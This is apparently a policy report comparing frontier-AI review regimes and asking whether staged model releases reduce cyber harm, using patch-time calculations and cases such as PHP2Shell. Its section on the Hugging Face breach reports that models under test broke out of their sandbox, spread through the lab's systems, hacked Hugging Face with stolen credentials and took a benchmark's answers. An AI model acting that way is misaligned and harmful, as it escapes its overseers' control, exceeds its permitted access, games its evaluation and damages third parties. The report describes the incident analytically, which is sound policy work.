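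| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Periodic outside evaluation | A federal judge | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of disaster | Court involved from the start | Further evaluations |
| Federation's proposal | The NSA's classified threshold | Assessment by a research centre | Federal agencies | 30 days of early access, as now | Secret for models, public for partners | None needed to launch | As now |
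| White House Accord | Company signs | Safety team and auditor | Nobody approves models | 31 December and 31 January | Due in January | None needed to launch | Outside audits |

### What each system would have required of GPT-5.6

A law triggered by training compute could have covered some of the three models and not others. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train them. Sol was probably above both thresholds, but Luna, the smallest, may have fallen below 10²⁶ operations. In that case, the FRONTIER Act would have let OpenAI release Luna without a risk report, which would have been reasonable because Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on most hacking tests. China's trigger does not depend on size, so a public chatbot using any of the three would have needed a filing.

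The other parts would have affected the preview and the public launch differently:

| System | Before the preview on 26 June | Before the public launch on 9 July | Who could have stopped the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Nothing, if the service was closed to the public | Tests, review and an accepted filing | The CAC, by not accepting the filing |
| EU AI Act | Notification, perhaps during training | Tests and safeguards, but no approval | Nobody under the Act until August |
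| Approval regulation | Approval to train and probably to deploy | Approval to deploy, if the preview did not already need it | The regulator, by not approving |
| FRONTIER Act | A risk report, public or confidential | A public risk report | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval | No approval | A federal judge |
| Federation's proposal | Voluntary assessment, and partners chosen by public criteria | Nothing more | Nobody, under the order |
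| White House Accord | No approval | No approval | Nobody, under the accord |

OpenAI could easily have supplied the proof under the FRONTIER Act, since its two technical reports on the models would have covered much of what the bill requires. A regulator deciding whether to approve Sol would have had a harder job, because OpenAI and the security firm Irregular got different test results on how much better Sol was at hacking than GPT-5.5. The regulator would have had to decide which results to trust, or order more tests and delay the model's release.

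The standard would have mattered most if the government had wanted to stop Sol altogether. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that disaster was foreseeable and imminent, which would have been very difficult because Sol had never completed a browser attack on its own. The FRONTIER Act would have given the commerce secretary more discretion, because a present risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack could be enough. Terra and Luna would have been harder to block under either bill, since GPT-5.5 already offered much the same help.

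None of the systems would have required officials to approve OpenAI's customers one by one, as Altman told his staff they were doing. The Federation's proposal would keep the government's role in choosing partners but make the criteria public. The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order to limit a model to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the secretary could still have listed permitted users. But the order would have had to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and OpenAI could have demanded a hearing.

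## Whether delaying general access reduces harm

A government that delays a model, by request or by licence, needs a reason to think the delay will help. The main one is that defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. This works only if four things are true:

1. The new model finds serious flaws that existing tools miss.
2. Developers repair the flaws, and users install the repairs, before the head start ends.
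3. Attackers have no comparable model in the meantime.
4. The flaws stay secret until the repairs are ready.

### What the partners found

Project Glasswing provides most of the evidence that new models find more software flaws than older ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but that only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

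Critics doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said it was "just not true" that the model found flaws better than others did, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

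Anthropic accepts that models already on sale can find large numbers of flaws. It claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at building attacks from them. If that is right, a head start for defenders matters most for a fairly small number of difficult flaws, because attackers could already look for the easier ones with existing models.

OpenAI reports larger repair figures for its Daybreak program. It says its scanning tool, Codex Security, has covered more than 30,000 codebases since March, and that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. These figures are good evidence that AI helps people repair software, but they don't show that keeping a model from the public helped, because the tool was in use three months before the GPT-5.6 preview.

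### How long repairs take

To repair a flaw, a developer must write a patch and users must then install it. Anthropic reported in May that high- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic said the number was low partly because many reports were recent and it had probably missed some patches, but also because maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

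The backlog remained months later. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, still under 2% of all findings. Unless most of the reports were very new, the two-week average must leave out the many unpatched flaws.

Companies repairing their own code were much quicker. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security and Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available.

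Installing patches can take longer than writing them. Verizon's annual study of more than 13,000 organisations found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine notes, so they don't include any effect of the 2026 models.

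Other measurements differ widely because they count different things. *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detecting a known-exploited flaw to closing it, counting each affected system separately. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* found that organisations took 159 days to fix half of their flaws, but that figure comes from older data and includes minor flaws that were not urgent.

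### The head start as a calculation

Let H be the useful head start in days. It runs from the day partners get the model until general release or the arrival of a comparable rival model, whichever comes first. Suppose that repairs take τ days on average and happen at a constant rate, so that an open flaw has the same chance of repair every day. The share repaired by the end of the head start is then:

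1 − e^(−H/τ)

With τ = 30, a 13-day head start, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, gives 1 − e^(−0.43), or about 35%. A 90-day head start gives about 95%. Mythos Preview's partners had roughly that long, since they got the model 93 days before GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale, although Anthropic briefly sold Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, in June.

The published repair times can replace the assumed 30 days. Several are medians, but the formula uses an average. If repairs happen at a constant rate, the average is the median divided by 0.693, so Verizon's median of 43 days becomes an average of about 62.

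| Repair time used | Repaired after 13 days | Repaired after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed average of 30 days | 35% | 95% |
| Anthropic: average of 14 days to write a patch | 60% | Over 99% |
| Qualys: median of 9 days to close a flaw on one system | 63% | Over 99% |
| Verizon: median of 43 days to patch fully | 19% | 77% |
| Empirical Security: half of all flaws fixed in 159 days | 6% | 32% |

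Most software needs both steps. If writing a patch takes a days on average and installing it takes b, the share of flaws with an installed repair is:

1 − (b·e^(−H/b) − a·e^(−H/a)) / (b − a)

If a fix takes an average of 14 days to write and another 62 to install, about 7% of systems would be patched after 13 days and about 70% after 90. A two-week preview is therefore far too short for software that thousands of hospitals and councils have to update themselves. It is long enough to help a company that runs its own online service, because its engineers can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

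The formula omits several things, and most of them make the head start look more useful than it is:

- Partners don't find every flaw on the first day. The repair of a flaw that they find on day 12 of a 13-day preview has barely started when the public gets the model.
- Repairs slow down. Empirical Security describes a "long tail" of flaws that stay open for a very long time, so the 90-day figures are probably too high.
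- Defenders would have found and repaired some of the same flaws with older models.
- An attacker may need only one open flaw, so repairing 95% of them does not necessarily prevent 95% of the harm.
- A patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

The last point mattered in July, when the security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites. The firm said attackers were using the flaw less than two days after the patch came out. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that researchers were reverse-engineering the patch and circulating attack code that same weekend. Users who had not updated were in more danger after the patch came out than before.

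Attackers are often ahead of defenders even without a patch to study. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used and found that, for half of them, attackers had a working attack before the flaw became public.

The formula can also understate the useful head start, because it treats general release as the day attackers get everything. A hosted model's safeguards still block much of what attackers would ask for after release. If the safeguards hold, the head start lasts longer than the preview.

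### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October its developers repaired two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, after an audit that used AI. In the more serious one, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on a server without logging in.

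The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, give most of the dates:

- **2024:** A PHP developer noticed signs of the memory problem. Nobody found a practical attack, and the security team could not agree on a fix.
- **30 July 2026:** The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that helps open-source maintainers.
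- **11 August:** Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day.
- **24 August:** Wiz, another security firm, reported further ways to attack it.
- **18 October:** Developers finished the fix, which changed 390 files.
- **20 October:** News of the flaws leaked.
- **21 October:** PHP released the patches, a day earlier than planned.

The repair took 71 days from the first report in August. A 13-day head start would have ended with 58 days of work left.

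The leak had several sources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, someone posted anonymously on a technology forum and later claimed not to have known about the embargo. A security firm then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation also accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up.

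Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. But *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded at the end of the month that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted".

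The October fix was also incomplete. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from that fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

The case supports part of the argument for giving defenders a head start. Defenders using AI proved that the flaw was dangerous, which led to a fix after two years of indecision. But two teams found the same flaw on the same day, and a third did within two weeks, so an attacker with similar tools could probably have found it too. The secret also got out because people talked, not because anyone released a model. A preview that gives many organisations lists of unrepaired flaws makes such leaks more likely.

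The case is weaker evidence about delaying a whole model, because Sol had been on general sale since 9 July, before the audit started. OpenAI was still restricting the most sensitive security functions, which may have slowed attackers, but nobody can tell whether an attacker tried to find this flaw with Sol and failed.

### Defenders left off the list

Critics argue that delay leaves companies without early access exposed for longer, because they can't use the new model to check their own systems. But attackers don't have the new model during the preview either, so an excluded company is in roughly the same position as it was the week before. It also benefits when a partner repairs software they both use, and it can use older models, as the Claude Security figures show. The objection becomes much stronger if attackers have a comparable model from another source, because the delay then restricts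 only the defenders.

The delay also excludes people who would have found flaws in other companies' software. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) reports that Searchlight Cyber found the WordPress flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wordfence saw the first clear attack attempt on 17 July, so unless Searchlight was one of the unnamed preview partners, it found the flaw within eight days of Sol's public launch. In that case, a longer preview would have delayed the repair of a flaw in a very widely used program. It is hard to write a partner list that includes everyone who might make such a discovery.

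### Open-weight and Chinese models

The head start ends when a rival releases a comparable model, even if the first developer hasn't released its own. The 90-day Chinese lag that one of Reuters' sources mentioned is a rough figure for AI in general, and the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so nobody could withdraw them from attackers after release.

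If the estimate is about right, it limits what a long delay can achieve, though it doesn't undermine a 13-day preview. Under the calculation using Verizon's repair times, about 77% of flaws would have complete patches by day 90. Holding the model back for another three months would mostly keep it from defenders, since attackers could by then download something similar. The 93 days between Mythos Preview and Sol's launch suggest that American competitors impose much the same limit.

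The White House's August framework leaves out open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. A voluntary system depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

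Delaying general access may slow rival developers a little. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. A competitor can't easily do this with a model that only 20 vetted organisations can use. A short preview would have little effect, since the copying could start on the day of general release.

### The Hugging Face breach

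Limiting which customers can use a model does not contain it inside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI was testing Sol and a more capable research prototype on the ExploitGym hacking tasks. It had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and turned off the usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server.

According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to break out. They moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They used stolen passwords and other previously unknown flaws to break into its systems and took the answers from a database.

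Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. It found unauthorised access to some internal datasets, but no tampering with its public models.

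OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a rule about customers would not have applied to it. Neither would the executive order's 30-day review, which comes before a planned release to partners. A longer preview of Sol would not have helped either, because OpenAI could have run the same test whether Sol had 20 customers or millions.

Supporters of delay can fairly reply that they never meant it to solve this problem. A rule on who can buy a model does not rule out better isolation, monitoring during tests and security checks before testing starts. OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach, which somewhat slowed its research. But a government that focuses mostly on the date of public release could easily neglect the months before it, when the model already exists and testers are deliberately switching off its safeguards.

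The breach also illustrates the problem with partner lists, since OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the attack. While investigating, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Open models can thus help defenders whose requests are blocked by hosted models, although they also shorten the head start that staged access provides.

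### Faults that a small preview would miss

The second argument for delay is that a small preview reveals faults before they affect many people. If a filter blocks half of a programmer's normal work, the fault disrupts 20 companies instead of millions of customers. The partners are also experts who can describe the problem clearly, and the developer can fix it before the launch.

Giving partners access first works well for finding common faults. If a fault affects one organisation in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 partners runs into it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it affects one in 100, the chance drops to 18%. These figures assume a random sample of organisations, but the partners are large companies with close ties to OpenAI.

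A preview like the one for GPT-5.6 would be likely to miss several kinds of fault:

- Problems that affect ordinary users. The preview did not include ChatGPT, so it could reveal little about how teenagers or people in a mental health crisis would use the models.
- Deliberate misuse by customers.
- Failures in unusual but urgent work. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face caused trouble only when someone submitted thousands of real attack commands, which a partner would do only if it happened to suffer an attack during those 13 days.
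- Harm that develops slowly, such as users gradually trusting the model too much.
- Misbehaviour in the developer's own tests, where the safeguards are off.

A preview also prevents less harm when the developer can correct the fault later. OpenAI can change a hosted model's filters after millions of people have started using it, so an over-cautious filter is a nuisance it can fix within days. A preview is more useful for faults that do lasting damage before anyone can respond, but those often arise from rare or malicious use, which 20 trusted organisations are least likely to encounter. The same small trial would be much more useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct it after release.

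## Secrecy, favouritism and competition

Even if a short delay gives defenders useful time, the way officials run it can cause harm. Critics complain that companies can't follow rules they haven't seen, that officials could use access to reward friends and punish critics, and that review may protect the largest AI companies from competition.

### Rules that few people have read

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in early June that the new executive order would in effect create a licensing system. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, apparently not even the administration. Ball has also announced that he is moving to OpenAI, which has an interest in how reviews work.

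By August the government had written rules but had shown them only to companies it invited. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more burdensome than anything from the Biden administration.

Some critics of the secrecy strongly support government review. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to President Trump to praise his reported plan to screen frontier models before release. In August, it complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected more to who was in charge. She argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington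 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

These critics disagree about how strict the rules should be, but many agree that the rules should be public. On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for small government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI rules without having seen the administration's.

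Secrecy can also weaken the review, which depends on companies volunteering. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the August briefing might not take part in the review because they knew too little about it.

### What has to stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the cyber tests. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but some of the software flaws in the test may have been in its training data. Keeping a benchmark classified makes this less likely. Publishing it could also expose unpatched flaws or reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. If the government published the exact cut-off score, a developer could adjust a model to fall just below it.

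These reasons justify much less secrecy than the government has chosen:

| Part of the system | Does it need secrecy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and unpatched flaws | Yes | Publishing them would spoil the test and help attackers |
| Exact cut-off score | Probably | Developers could aim just below it |
| General description of the threshold | No | OpenAI already publishes its own thresholds |
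| Contact office, deadlines and appeals | No | They tell an attacker nothing useful |
| Criteria for trusted partners | No | They describe types of organisation, not weaknesses |
| Names of trusted partners | Sometimes | Partners could become targets, but Anthropic named its Glasswing launch partners |
| Findings about a model | Partly | The developer needs the details, and the public could get a summary after repairs |
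| Legal authority | No | Companies need it to know whether they can refuse |

In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators sensibly asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked what process a restricted company could use, including notice, deadlines, a chance to submit technical evidence and some form of appeal. Secret evidence need not rule out an appeal, because American judges can examine classified material in private.

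Even the companies under review may not be able to use classified findings. According to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, only a handful of people at the frontier labs have the necessary security clearances. Officials could therefore be barred from describing a fault to the engineer who has to fix it.

### What would count as favouritism

Roytburg and Nolan report critics' fear that an informal system with no published criteria or appeals gives officials unchecked power to decide which companies reach the market. Unequal results alone would not prove that officials had abused this power, because models and companies differ. Stronger evidence would be that:

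- officials treated equally capable models differently without a technical reason;
- officials linked a decision to a company's opinions;
- the government's own behaviour contradicted the danger it cited;
- a penalty reached far beyond that danger.

The restrictions of June 2026 provide little such evidence. Anthropic got an export order and OpenAI got only a request, but officials had a report of a specific way around Fable's safeguards. No comparable report about GPT-5.6 has become public. The Fable report came from researchers at Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). The report is therefore unlikely to have begun as a political attack, although officials still chose how to respond.

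Two weeks later, OpenAI also had to limit its newest models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the government had not singled Anthropic out. The government then let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5, while OpenAI's preview had about 20 partners, so the government did not treat Anthropic worse in every respect.

However, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. That looks like unequal treatment unless officials were worried about Fable's other abilities, and their letter was too vague to show whether they were.

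According to The Economist, the Washington Post reported that officials removed some companies outside the United States from OpenAI's proposed partner list. That would contradict the White House's later claim that OpenAI had the final say over its partners. Excluding foreign companies could help their American competitors, though it is not necessarily favouritism. Nobody has published the companies' names, so outsiders can't check whether location was the only reason for removing them.

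The withheld emails approving partners would be much better evidence. Researchers could use the names in them to compare similar applicants and see whether political connections predicted who got access. Such checks would matter even more if the government took the stake in OpenAI that the two sides have discussed, because officials would then be reviewing competitors of a company the government partly owned.

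### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A separate dispute provides much stronger evidence that the administration has punished a critic. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make its Claude models available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, war secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

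When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites several kinds of evidence:

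- Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump called it "radical left" and "woke".
- The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, finished after it had taken two of the three measures.
- The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than other "black box" models.
- The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and the government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.

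Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and broken the law on supply-chain risks. She rejected Anthropic's constitutional claim about the separation of powers and said the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from someone else.

The government's best defence is that a military needs suppliers it trusts. A government lawyer told an appeals court in May that Anthropic might impose "new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

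After the August ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and a second case, about a designation under a different law, was still pending in Washington. The appeals court there had refused in April to suspend that designation, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

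Lin's ruling concerned government purchasing, not the review of new models, and no court has found that the June export order was retaliation. But the ruling makes it harder to accept an unexplained security claim from the same administration. It also shows that courts can check officials, though slowly. Anthropic got a temporary injunction within a month, but the ruling on the merits took six months, and a new model could easily fall behind the frontier in that time.

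### How review could help large companies

One way large developers could benefit from review is by learning the rules first. A developer that knows the rules can design its tests around them months before a competitor learns what to test. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three leading labs saw the framework in draft, while smaller and open-source developers largely missed even the August preview. A few smaller companies did attend the preview, and a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more".

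Large companies also have an advantage because they can more easily afford to comply. Suppose a review costs $5 million in secure computing, lawyers and staff time. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. Governments can reduce the burden on small companies with exemptions. The FDA, for example, charged about $4.3 million to review most new drugs in fiscal year 2025 but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

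Review could also help labs market their models. Smaller labs told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". Officials have not created such a label, but a bank choosing between two models might reasonably treat a federal review as a sign of safety.

Trusted partners could also gain an advantage over their own competitors. A security firm that gets a model two weeks early can learn to use it, improve its products and win customers before its rivals get access. Anthropic reduced this advantage by limiting Glasswing partners to defensive work. The GPT-5.6 partners had Codex, a general programming tool, so they could probably build new products as well as repair old ones. Nobody has published evidence of how much business any partner gained.

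The framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, which is the best reply to the competition argument. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. A smaller developer can therefore release a model while OpenAI waits for officials to finish a review. In that case, review burdens the leading developers and helps their competitors catch up.

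The exemption is a benefit, but it has limits. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They might avoid the cost of a review but have no way to earn the customer trust that comes with one. A small developer of closed models would also lose the exemption when its model reached the frontier, just when it could start taking customers from the largest companies.

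### Evidence from older licensing systems

Economists worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to a Hoover Institution discussion, Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that occupational licences limit competition, raise prices and help existing practitioners at the public's expense. Later research supports much of this. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, found that about 85% of state licensing boards must by law consist mostly of active members of the profession. Blair and Chung (2019) estimated that licensing reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

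Some of these requirements have little to do with danger. The Institute for Justice's *Questionable Burdens* reports that several low-risk occupations demand more education and experience than emergency medical technicians need. Five states require no such training for commercial heating and cooling contractors, while Rhode Island requires eight years. The institute campaigns against these licences, but safety alone does not easily explain the differences between states.

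Medical devices are a closer comparison, because companies develop them and a federal agency reviews each new type. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waited about 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the next company. Small companies were less likely to go first. The newness of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval became meaningfully faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. That is a good reason to expect published AI rules to shorten reviews and help smaller developers, although a voluntary 30-day review is much less demanding than device approval.

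Industry capture of the AI review process is a risk, but so far no one has shown that it has happened. The three leading labs gained influence by commenting on a draft, but the framework still put their closed models under review and left out competing open models. If the labs had fully captured the regulator, the framework would probably have covered the open models and exempted their own.

Officials' lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than the consultation. The Economist reports that senior staff have been leaving the national cyber director's office and that the Commerce Department has few in-house technical experts. Reviewers who can't run or interpret the tests will have to rely on the companies' explanations. That risk could grow under Google's preferred system, an industry-funded body like those that oversee brokerage firms and the power grid.

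### What delay has cost

No developer has published a measured loss from a delayed release. Ball argues that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's warning that "every week of delay" cuts into that period. GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rough idea of the scale. If OpenAI had launched it to everyone on 26 June, the model would have had 69 days before Astra's first release on 3 September. The preview took up 13 of those days, or about 19%. OpenAI probably lost a much smaller share of its revenue, because it could still sell GPT-5.5 during the preview and Sol after Astra came out.

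Ball also argues that nobody will spend $100 billion on data centres to serve only the 100 or so companies that the government allows. That is a strong argument against permanent restrictions, but it barely applies to a two-week preview.

The financial evidence on Anthropic is mostly forecasts and warnings. After the government lifted the export controls, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead from about $627 billion towards $720 billion. Its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so it expected the controls to matter mainly if other things also went badly. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists government actions as a risk to revenue. Companies selling shares have to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't show that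 Anthropic has lost money.

The Pentagon case provides better evidence of how customers react. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its FDA work. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but this was its own estimate. These losses came from the blacklisting, not from a delayed launch.

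Claims that delay drives customers to China are plausible but poorly supported. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told The Economist that many companies had prepared to switch to Chinese open-weight models if there were more disruption. Preparing a backup takes much less work than switching, and no one has published a count of companies that did switch. The five senators noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after Anthropic's June suspension. They did not name the lab or show that the suspension caused the rise.

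The Economist put Chinese models six to ten months behind American ones, a larger gap than the 90 days in other estimates. By its estimate, a 13-day delay would use up only 4% to 7% of the American lead. Repeated or unpredictable delays could do more damage, because a foreign customer choosing a supplier for several years has to consider the risk of future delays.

The diplomatic harm is also hard to measure. At the end of June, the United States trusted Britain's AI Security Institute with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's newest model, Sol, but the institute could not use Mythos 5. By late July it was testing Mythos 5, so the gap lasted weeks at most. The senators warned that allies might stop relying on American models, but gave no example of a government that had done so.
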